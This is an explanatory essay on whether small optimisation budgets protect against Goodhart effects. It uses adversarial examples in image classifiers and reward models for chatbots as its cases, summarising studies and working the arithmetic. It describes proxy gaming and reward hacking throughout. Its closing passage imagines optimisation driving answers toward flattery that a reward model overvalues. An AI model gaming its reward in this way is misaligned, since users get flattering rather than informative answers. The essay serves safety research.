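# Adversarial vulnerability of learned proxies under small optimisation budgets

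## What a small optimisation budget is, and why it was expected to be safe

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows. It can often name a picture correctly despite heavy random noise, yet misname it after a change too slight for anyone to see, because a search chose that change to fool it. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

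The classifier is one example of a learned proxy, a model that developers train to produce a measurable score in place of what they care about, the true value. A reward model is another example. It learns from human or machine judgements to score a chatbot's answers, and developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Because the scores are imperfect, a common precaution is to set a small optimisation budget, which limits how far or how hard the search may go. Adversarial examples are a problem for this precaution because the change that fools the classifier is also small.

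### Goodhart's law, with and without extremes

The general worry is older than modern machine learning. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to pick whichever measure of money had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the property boom might have weakened them anyway, but he noticed that the measures that banks had targeted seemed to fare worst. That year he told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He describes the remark as a throwaway joke, based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. It is easiest to find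 in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, a chapter on Britain's troubles with the monetary system it adopted in 1971.

The amount of "pressure" in that sentence is unspecified. The central banks had adopted a target, but they had not searched through millions of policies for the one that scored highest on a measure.

Later versions of Goodhart's law, mostly from writers on AI risk, refer to the strength of the optimisation. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, describes optimisation by "a powerful AI". Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, also starts from a powerful agent and predicts that the problem will grow with the agent's power. The plainest statement is in Maier, Maier and David (2025), *Take Goodhart Seriously*: "If optimization is limited, the risk is contained."

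Maier and colleagues rely on theorems about ranking candidates by the proxy and keeping an ever smaller top fraction. The effect of this selection depends on the tails of the true value and the proxy's error. (A heavy-tailed quantity takes extreme values far more often than an exponential distribution would.) If the true value has a heavier tail than the error, further selection stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, selection becomes useless and then harmful. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes the same effort to distinguish proxies that help the true goal from proxies that harm it. But the theorems describe the limit as the fraction kept approaches zero, so they do not establish what the first modest cut does.

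In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model how people can game a score without extreme changes to any one trait. A statistician fits a linear formula to unmanipulated data, as a lender might to score borrowers, and publishes it. Later applicants can shift each of their recorded traits, at a cost that grows with the square of the shift. An applicant does best by shifting trait j by β_j/c, where β_j is the trait's coefficient and c sets how steep the cost is. The score then overshoots by the sum of β_j²/c. With a hundred traits, each with coefficient 0.1, and c = 1, every trait moves by 0.1 and the score by 1. Raising c shrinks the overshoot, but no finite cost removes it unless the statistician corrects for the manipulation in advance, which the paper shows how to do when the costs are known. When c is the same for every trait, the shifts are proportional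 to the coefficients, so applicants follow the formula's gradient, the direction in which the score climbs fastest.

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple models of them. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus a random error, so selecting high scores also selects high errors. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher alters a grade without the student learning any more. In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals games the measure.

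Of the kinds of proxy failure Manheim and Garrabrant describe, only the extremal kind needs extreme values. Regressional error begins with the slightest selection, and they regard it as unavoidable. Altering a single grade is enough to produce causal error. In one of their adversarial models, the second agent designs its own metric so that "even weak selection" hijacks the first agent's choice. Although these last three kinds don't require much optimisation, Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of all the effects depends on how much optimisation power is applied.

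The word "adversarial" can mislead here, because an adversarial example requires a search but not a second agent with its own goals. Among the four kinds of Goodhart failure, the closest is extremal Goodhart, in the version where a relationship learned from a limited range of cases fails outside that range. Adversarial examples are unusual because a change too small to see can take an input outside the range, and the score there need not be extreme.

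### Five units for a budget

People who call a search small or mild may have quite different quantities in mind.

Work on images usually limits the distance from a starting input. This distance may be the largest change to any one pixel value or the straight-line distance over all the values together, and the two can differ greatly for the same change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest single change is 0.01, while the straight-line distance is about 3.9.

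Language-model training usually limits the policy instead, that is, the distribution over outputs that the system produces. The base policy is that distribution before optimisation. The customary measure of drift between the two is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

KL(π‖π₀) = average over outputs y drawn from π of log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the base policy. The formula averages, over answers drawn from π, the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under π than under π₀. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

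The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, and a cap on it can serve as a budget by itself. With a cap of 16, no output may become more than 16 times as probable as it was. Such a cap limits every output separately, whereas KL is an average over outputs.

A budget can also be a number of samples. Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and in this case the units convert neatly. Rank the answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the base policy u is uniform, and the largest of n independent draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. That expression is also the density ratio, so the ratio never exceeds n. Its average logarithm under the new policy is

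log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats.

Many papers give this value as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, there are two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The difference hardly matters for long texts. It is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer, so with n = 16 and no answer more likely than one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) finds that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs, each with its own score, and the scores vary continuously.

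Finally, a budget may count queries to the proxy or steps along its gradient. This limits effort, but it is a poor measure of how far the input moves. A thousand tiny steps can leave the input close to where it started, while a few gradient steps can reach an input that random sampling would not find in any feasible number of draws.

Mroueh also calculates how far best-of-n diverges from the base policy using several other measures, and the same policy can look modest or drastic depending on the measure. In the table below, total variation is the share of probability that has moved from some outputs to others (its maximum is 1), and reversed KL takes the average under the base policy instead of the new one. The figures are exact in the continuous case and upper bounds otherwise.

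| Samples n | KL (nats) | Reversed KL (nats) | Total variation | Highest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 0.78 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 | 0.99 | 1,000 |

At 1.8 nats, more than three quarters of the probability has already moved. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000 samples, though it may sound like a small step up from 5.9.

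The mismatch can be far worse for policies other than best-of-n. For example, a policy might behave like the base policy except that, once in a hundred answers, it produces a fixed string that has probability 10⁻²⁰ under the base policy. Its KL from the base policy is about 0.4 nats, less than a quarter of the value for best-of-16, but its density ratio at that string is 10¹⁸.

### The hope, and the objection to it

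There were reasonable grounds for expecting small budgets to be safe. Developers commonly train a language model to maximise its average reward minus β times the KL from the base policy, where β sets how strongly drift is penalised. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, so it reweights the base distribution rather than replacing it. Beirami and colleagues explain that people want the KL to be small because this implies that the model largely keeps the abilities it had. Experience with reward models also showed that true quality tends to rise with optimisation before it falls, so stopping while it was still rising looked sensible.

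A theorem by Mroueh also supports the expectation of safety. If proxy scores under the base policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). At 1.8 nats that limit is 1.9σ, even for a policy that an attacker designed. If the true value has equally light tails, the same inequality limits how far its average can fall.

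That guarantee is real but loose. If a proxy ranked answers exactly backwards, best-of-16 would select the worst of the 16 answers, still at 1.8 nats. If quality is normally distributed, the average answer would drop by almost 1.8 standard deviations, to a level that only about 4% of the original answers fell below. Real reward models are nowhere near that bad, but the example shows that nats measure how far the policy has moved, regardless of direction.

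Maier and colleagues hope that early stopping will help, which means halting the optimisation before the breaking point, with a safety margin. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so it is hard to know whether a given stopping point leaves any margin. Arbital proposes "mild optimization", a design that does not optimise as hard as it can. One worked-out version is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. Arbital concedes that an imperfect definition of mildness might have a loophole that allows a lot of optimisation.

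The objection is that searching for high proxy scores also favours places where the proxy's score is too high, so the small step the search chooses is not typical of small steps. If such errors lie close to the starting point, limiting the step size does not stop the search from reaching them.

A toy case from Arbital shows how little searching this can take. There are ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the estimates of their worth are off by about 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the estimates are off by about 100. None of the estimates is biased. An agent that picks the highest estimate lands on one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because only their estimates have errors large enough to come out on top. The actions it picks are worth about −17 on average, compared with −5 for choosing at random, while the winning estimate averages close to 100. The agent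 only chose among ten options, which amounts to 2.3 nats from a uniform start.

This argument shows only what could happen. It depends on large errors coinciding with bad outcomes, and whether they do in an actual reward model is an empirical question.

### Wrong scores and worse outcomes

Two separable problems arose in the ten-action case. The first was score inflation, in which the proxy score rises without a matching rise in true value. The second was true loss, in which true value falls below what the base policy gives without optimisation.

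Inflation without loss is common and sometimes benign. If the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, best-of-16 raises the average score by about 2.5 and the average true value by about 1.25. Half the apparent gain is error, but the optimisation was still worth doing. Arbital credits Garrabrant with the general observation that when a visible and a hidden quantity are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the option with the highest visible quantity is still the best way to get a high hidden one.

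Hennessy and Goodhart's borrowers are an intermediate case. Their scores rise while their actual prospects of repaying stay the same, so the lender suffers inflation, but the borrowers also spend effort on manipulation that a prudent lender will have discounted anyway. The British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India would be a clear case of true loss. In the story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", the bounty led people to breed cobras and left more of them than before.

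The altered picture is an example of an inflated score. Its content is unchanged and only the label is wrong, so a loss follows if somebody acts on the label. Inflation and true loss are harder to separate with a chatbot, because the search that raises the score also produces the answer that a user reads. A high score on a bad answer establishes inflation, but establishing true loss requires comparing that answer with what the base policy would have written.

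## Image classifiers: large random noise against a small chosen change

An experimenter can add random noise or a chosen change of known length to the same picture and compare their effects on the label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples in deep networks this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They were looking for exceptions to the general assumption that a network that labels new pictures well will also be right about any picture extremely close to one it already gets right.

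They started with a picture x that the network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a deep network, so their program minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

Here the loss is small when the network gives the altered picture the label l, and c sets how heavily the search penalises a long r. The search succeeded on every picture tested, in every network. One network was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The changes that fooled it averaged 0.0065 per pixel value, and it labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper as an ostrich.

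The clearest comparison with noise comes from MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, which misclassified 1.54% of new digits. On its training digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3%. Changes chosen to cause errors, averaging 0.065 per pixel, made the network misclassify every digit. In another demonstration, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

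The altered digits also fooled other networks, though less often. Those made to fool the 200-unit network caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with 100-unit layers, which had made no errors under the larger random noise of 0.1. The weakness was therefore not just an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues described the errors as "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. Their explanation suggests that deep networks are strangely irregular, and later work mostly replaced it with a simpler one.

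### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a plain linear formula has the same weakness if it has enough inputs. Suppose a classifier computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

from n pixel values and picks a label according to whether s is above or below some threshold. An attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

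ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any pixel is still ε, however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

If each change keeps its size but its sign is set by a coin toss, each pixel is equally likely to raise or lower the score, so the average effect is zero. The variance of the effect is ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If the weights all have size m, the standard deviation is εm√n, so the chosen signs move the score √n times as far as random signs typically do. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is about 388.

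This factor is the best case for the attacker. If the weights follow a normal distribution around zero, the ratio is about 0.8√n. If the formula depends on a single pixel, the ratio is 1, and random signs do as well as chosen ones half the time. The attacker's advantage comes from lining up many weak influences. The hundred-trait lending score from Hennessy and Goodhart has the same structure, so random shifts would typically move it only a tenth as far as shifts of the same size chosen by the applicants.

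Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that most behave almost linearly over short distances, partly because designers prefer nearly linear components, which are easier to train. They tested this with a one-step attack that computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves the pixel by ε in the direction of that sign. This attack is the right one for a linear model and should work poorly on a strongly curved one.

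On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the single step caused an error rate of 89.4% in a deep network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people still read them easily. The error rate of a simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, a smaller ε of 0.1 caused an error rate of 87.15% in a convolutional network. The step needs only one gradient, which is about the smallest budget a gradient search can have.

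As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also retrained the MNIST network on digits with random changes of plus or minus ε at each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits. When they trained on attacked digits instead, a method now known as adversarial training, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Both kinds of training used changes of the same size, but random changes hardly ever point in a harmful direction, so the network learned little from them about resisting harmful ones.

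*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses a toy example to show why a classifier might come to depend on many weak influences. Half the pictures contain a vertical line and are slightly brighter, by an amount a per pixel. The other half contain a horizontal line and are darker by a. No linear formula can detect which way the line runs, but total brightness separates the two classes, so a linear classifier that measures brightness makes no errors. Subtracting slightly more than a from every pixel of a vertical-line picture flips its label without moving the line. Brightness was an accurate proxy for orientation in every picture in the data, but a tiny uniform change was enough to make it wrong.

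### Curved boundaries and half-aimed searches

The √n argument is exact only for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends it to classifiers with curved decision boundaries, the surfaces where the label changes. Let r be the straight-line distance from a picture to the nearest boundary, and let d be the number of pixel values. If the boundary is flat enough, a change in a random direction must be about √d·r long to switch the label.

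The boundary is flat enough for the theorem if its curvature times r is small, and this requirement gets stricter as the number of pixels grows. To define the curvature, consider the largest ball on each side of the boundary that touches it at a given point without crossing it. The curvature is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary.

A search can find nearby errors without full control of the picture. The paper also considers an attacker who is limited to m randomly chosen directions but can use the best combination of them. The distance to an error is then about √(d/m)·r. With only 1% of the directions available, the attacker needs a change ten times as long as the ideal one, which can still be invisible in a large photograph.

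Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks that were standard at the time, using 1,000 pictures for each. They found the smallest change within a random subspace that altered the network's label, and divided its size by the size the formula predicted. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the subspace had only 1% as many dimensions as the full space. They could not measure the curvature of the decision boundaries in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the decision regions. In these slices the boundaries looked nearly straight, except at corners where two of them met.

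One demonstration restricted the change to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", overlaid at various positions and sizes. The best combination made the network classify the picture as a pineapple, though a viewer could not tell the altered picture from the original. These directions weren't strictly random, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but nobody had chosen the words for their effect on the classifier.

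### From errors under noise to errors nearby

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close the nearest error must be to an image, given how often the classifier fails when random noise is added to that image.

Take a correctly labelled picture and make many noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Let μ be the share of copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, the only part of the noise that can cause an error is the part perpendicular to the boundary. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. An error occurs when it exceeds d, which from here on stands for the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error. So μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable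 falls below t, and therefore

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues use the example of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, there must be an error at distance 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values. The classifier is still correct after 99% of random changes of that length, but a chosen change more than twenty times shorter can cause an error. In three dimensions, the same formula gives noise of length 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the error. The gap comes from high dimension and doesn't require a peculiarly shaped boundary.

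They then tested this formula on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, versions of both trained on noisy pictures, and a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. For each test picture, they estimated the noise level that produced a 1% error rate. They searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the picture back whenever it exceeds the allowed distance. Most pictures lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than predicted.

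The prediction is less accurate for a single picture. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle" when the noise had a length of 31.4. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When Ford and colleagues searched for any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than predicted for a poodle error. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the search had to go further than predicted. All the measured distances are upper limits, because a search can miss the nearest error.

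For the noisy copies themselves, a classifier can't escape the formula by having a very irregular set of errors. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, implies that if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and any other shape brings errors closer. The theorem doesn't cover the clean picture at the centre of the cloud, whose nearest error could be further away. Ford and colleagues measured the distances for five networks and found them close to the limit.

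This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors lie in rare pockets. In the slices that Ford and colleagues drew, the error the attack found usually belonged to the same large region as the errors noise found, and differed only in being nearer to the clean picture. Random noise reaches that region only occasionally because almost all of its length lies in directions that don't affect the label.

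### The same example with a KL budget

The distances above can be restated in nats. Ford and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it is simple arithmetic on their example. Treat the cloud of noisy copies as the base policy, and let the new policy be the same cloud moved by a distance δ without changing its shape. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width,

KL = δ²/(2σ²)

With δ = 0.233 and σ = 0.1, this comes to 2.7 nats. The formula includes only the length of the move, although the move's effect on the error rate depends almost entirely on its direction.

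| Move of the cloud by 0.233 | KL (nats) | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| In a typical random direction | 2.7 | about 1.1%, or 0.9% if it points slightly away |
| Straight towards the errors | 2.7 | 50% |
| Straight away from the errors | 2.7 | about 0.0002% |

The first and third rows follow from the formula for d, since a cloud centred on the boundary has half its copies on each side. For the random direction, only about 1/√3,072 of the move's length is perpendicular to the boundary. This perpendicular part is 0.0042 long, or 4% of a standard deviation, so the error rate becomes Φ(−2.33 + 0.04), about 1.1%.

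Moving the cloud towards the errors is also the most efficient use of the budget. Under Mroueh's theorem, no policy at 2.7 nats can raise the average of a normally distributed score by more than 2.33 standard deviations. The chosen shift raises the classifier's score for the wrong label by exactly that much, while moving the cloud a distance that nobody would notice in the picture.

Best-of-n causes somewhat fewer errors at the same KL. Picking the best of 40 noisy copies also gives a KL of about 2.7 nats. If the selection favours copies nearest to the wrong label, the selected copy is misclassified whenever at least one of the 40 is, with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%. Best-of-40 also limits the density ratio to 40, so no ranking of the copies could raise the 1% error rate above 40%, whereas the shifted cloud has no such limit.

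The example is a limited model of chatbots because a search in a Gaussian cloud around a picture can move in any of 3,072 directions by any amount, while a language model has to produce words. It still shows that a KL budget can leave errors as rare as before or make them fifty times as common.

### How far defended classifiers have come

Adversarial training remains the most widely studied defence, now usually with stronger attacks than a single gradient step. The standard comparison is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 models with ordinary ones. These are the most robust models for each test:

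| Test pictures | Largest allowed change | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in straight-line distance | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may miss some recent progress. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, defended models averaged 8.5 percentage points below undefended models of the same design.

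In the CIFAR-10 test with straight-line distance, the best model withstood AutoAttack on 87% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, more than twice the distance of 0.23 in Ford and colleagues' example. On ImageNet, a change of at most 4/255 per value still lowers the best model's accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. Some failures at these distances may not be the model's fault. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which CIFAR-10 robustness grows with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked pictures fool people too. The old label is no longer a fair standard for those pictures, because the change has altered what a viewer sees. The 90% ceiling must be an extrapolation, since the leaderboard's best result is 75%.

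Training can widen the safe radius without closing the gap between chosen and random changes. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training gained most of its robustness by lowering the error rate under noise, as expected from the isoperimetric inequality. By the same inequality, for the typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture to be as far from an error as the noise is long, Φ⁻¹(μ) would have to reach −55, which means an error rate below about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹. Practical training falls far short of this. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, it labelled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of new ones.

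The inequality does not rule out a network that resists small changes to clean pictures but handles noise poorly, and one defence produced such a network. A well-known adversarially trained MNIST network resists small changes, yet under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 it got 78.2% correct, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes per pixel. This suits digits that are almost black and white already. Under noise that corrupts a fifth of the pixels completely, the network scored only 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary one.

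Protecting a network against one kind of change can fail to protect it against another, or even make it more vulnerable. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 55% on pictures with severely altered contrast, compared with about 85% for the ordinary network. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, attacks models under three measures of distance, on the grounds that a test with only one can miss a model's worst failures.

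Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched well outside the distances that such training covers. They took four ImageNet classifiers that had been trained against changes of 4/255 and kept between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. They searched for pictures that one classifier would confidently place in one object class and another classifier in a second. The search adjusted the 130 numbers fed to an image generator, rather than altering an existing photograph. Of these numbers, 128 were random noise and two set the mix of the two classes. The search used no gradients and tried 22 candidates per round for at most 500 rounds. It kept the noise vector within roughly the length that the generator normally receives, so it could vary the vector's direction more freely than its length.

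Sixty people then sorted the resulting 1,008 pictures into the same two classes. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time, while the classifiers used in the search matched it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The two classifiers disagree about every picture by construction, so exactly one of them matches any given answer and their average has to be 50%. This makes the chance-level result less damning. The more informative findings are that none of the four classifiers did noticeably better than the others, and that the search found so many pictures that people sorted consistently and one robust classifier got wrong.

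A fairer figure comes from 17 other defended classifiers that played no part in the search. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures that are hard for this family of models, so the difference is weak evidence of how the models handle everyday photographs. But the errors did carry over to these 17 models, much as Szegedy and colleagues' altered digits had fooled networks other than the one they were made for.

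## Whether an ordinary optimiser finds the errors an attacker finds

The researchers who fooled image classifiers were looking for errors, whereas someone who trains a chatbot against a reward model wants good answers and has no reason to look for the reward model's errors.

In *The Goodhart Game*, John Maxwell (2019) objects that the comparison between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law is little more than an intuition pump. An attacker picks an input because the model does badly on it, whereas an AI system optimising a score picks the input that scores highest. The model may be wrong about that input, but Maxwell thinks this only shows that models make errors, perhaps more of them on unfamiliar inputs, which everyone already knew.

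He also thinks attacks succeed too easily to be very informative. Suppose one model is right about 99% of inputs and another, whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, is right about 99.9%. They disagree on about 1.1% of inputs, so anyone with access to both can find a disagreement by trying about 90 ordinary inputs on average. The weaker model will be the wrong one in about 10 out of 11 disagreements. By this reasoning, every model with any errors is open to attack, and eliminating adversarial examples would require a model that makes no errors.

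A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that the argument proves too much. A cat detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats is worse than a perfect one, but such a close-up is far from any picture an attacker would probably start with. Maxwell replied that he counts as adversarial any error that somebody can find deliberately. His argument works under that definition, but it doesn't explain why errors lie so close to correctly labelled pictures, and those are the errors that matter for a small optimisation budget.

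The example does show that an attacker has some independent knowledge of the truth, while an ordinary optimiser has only the score. This knowledge might come from a more accurate model, or from a picture whose correct label is known and won't change if the pixel values change slightly. The attacker can use it to look for inputs where the score differs from the truth.

Maxwell proposes a contest that he thinks would measure the real problem better. Each entrant submits a program that receives labelled examples of an unknown function and tries to find the input where the function is highest. The program's penalty is its regret, which is the function's maximum minus its value at the chosen input. Harder versions include some wrong labels, restrict the choice to a region with few labelled examples, or make the function negative at most inputs and let the program abstain for a score of zero. Compared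 with this contest, the usual adversarial example is an "unusual special case" with only two options, one of which somebody has chosen to deceive the program. Maxwell suspects that having more options makes Goodhart's law easier to overcome, because the program can pick an input that already has a good label.

That is a sensible way to use a wide choice, but developers don't do it when they train a system to get the highest score. Choosing by score favours overestimates even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. In Arbital's ten-action example, the agent usually picked a bad action for this reason. Maxwell's contest would penalise the same mistake, so he and Arbital agree about the danger. They disagree about whether adversarial examples are good evidence of it, which depends on how far the direction that raises the score fastest is from the direction an attacker would choose.

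### Two gradients

Suppose the true value and the proxy are both linear near some starting point. Let v be the gradient of the true value and e the gradient of the proxy's error, so that the proxy's gradient is v + e. An ordinary optimiser follows v + e, while an attacker who wants the largest gap between the proxy and the true value follows e.

Let e be at right angles to v, with lengths of 10 and 1. The proxy's gradient then has length √101, or about 10.05. For a step of length 0.1 along it,

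gain in score = 0.1 × √101 ≈ 1.005

gain in true value = 0.1 × 1/√101 ≈ 0.010

About 99% of the optimiser's gain in score is error. The attacker's step would raise the score by 1.000 and leave the true value unchanged. The optimiser's step is only 5.7 degrees away from the attacker's, even though the optimiser did not search for errors.

Yet the true value still rises, by a tenth of what a step straight along v would have achieved, so this is score inflation without true loss. Shortening the step reduces the amount of error but leaves its share of the score gain at 99%. Similarly, one participant in a discussion of *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that mild optimisation in general weakens the bias behind the problem without removing it.

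The result depends on how steep the error is compared with the true value:

| Length of e, when v has length 1 | Angle between optimiser and attacker | Share of score gain that is error | True gain, compared with a step along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 1% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 45° | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 5.7° | 99% | 10% |

Maxwell's objection is right for the top row. An attacker can still inflate the score there, but an ordinary optimiser moves in a direction almost at right angles to the attacker's and gets nearly all the available benefit. Finding an adversarial example therefore doesn't show that ordinary optimisation will go wrong, unless the error is also steep compared with the true value.

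In undefended image classifiers, the error rises so steeply that a change viewers cannot see is enough to change the label. Adversarial training can make the rise less steep. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack Davis, 2024) describes how Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on handwritten digits and then attacked it. Successful attacks tended to make changes that a person would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

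Davis finds an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo more striking. They attacked adversarially trained classifiers by changing pictures by a straight-line distance of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The changes also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. Adversarial training seems to have shortened the gradient e until the score rose fastest in a direction that people also respond to. Davis takes this as a clue that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could largely remove such errors.

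A commenter on the essay doubts that adversarial training would work for a system that can choose its actions freely. The method needs a rule for which changes to defend against, and correct labels for the changed inputs. With pictures, developers assume that a small change doesn't change the correct label. An optimiser that may do anything can reach inputs far from any labelled example, where only new human judgements would help. Those are slow to collect, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that people also have exploitable weaknesses.

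### What turns inflation into loss

In the linear example, the true value falls exactly when v·e < −|v|², meaning that the error e has a component opposite to v that is longer than v itself. If v has length 1 and e has length 10, this happens once the angle between them exceeds 95.7 degrees, only 5.7 degrees past a right angle. At 100 degrees, a step of 0.1 raises the score by 0.99 and lowers the true value by 0.0075. If e points directly against v, the same step raises the score by 0.9 and lowers the true value by 0.1.

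A lean of 5.7 degrees is unlikely to arise by chance. If e has length 10 and points in a random direction in the space of 10,000 inputs, the cosine of its angle with v is typically about 0.01 in size. Loss requires a cosine below −0.1, which is ten standard deviations below the mean. So something would have to make the error oppose the true value. For example, raters might have preferred confident answers on questions where the more accurate answers were hesitant.

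True value can also fall if moving along e does damage of its own. Suppose that moving a distance a along e costs (c/2)a² in true value. A step of length t along the proxy's gradient then changes the true value by about

0.0995t − 0.495ct²

This is positive until t reaches about 0.2/c. If c is 2, the original step of 0.1 roughly breaks even. If c is 20, any step longer than 0.01 does harm. A small budget can work in this case, because a short enough step always helps. But the score rises by about 10 per unit of distance whatever c is, so it can't be used to tell where the safe range ends.

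There is no safe range if the loss in true value grows in proportion to the distance and is steep enough. With a loss of k per unit along e, the true value changes by t(0.0995 − 0.995k), which is negative for every t once k exceeds 0.1. Something like this can happen when quality and error compete for a limited resource. If an answer has a word limit and the reward model overvalues flattery, every flattering sentence, even the first, replaces an informative one.

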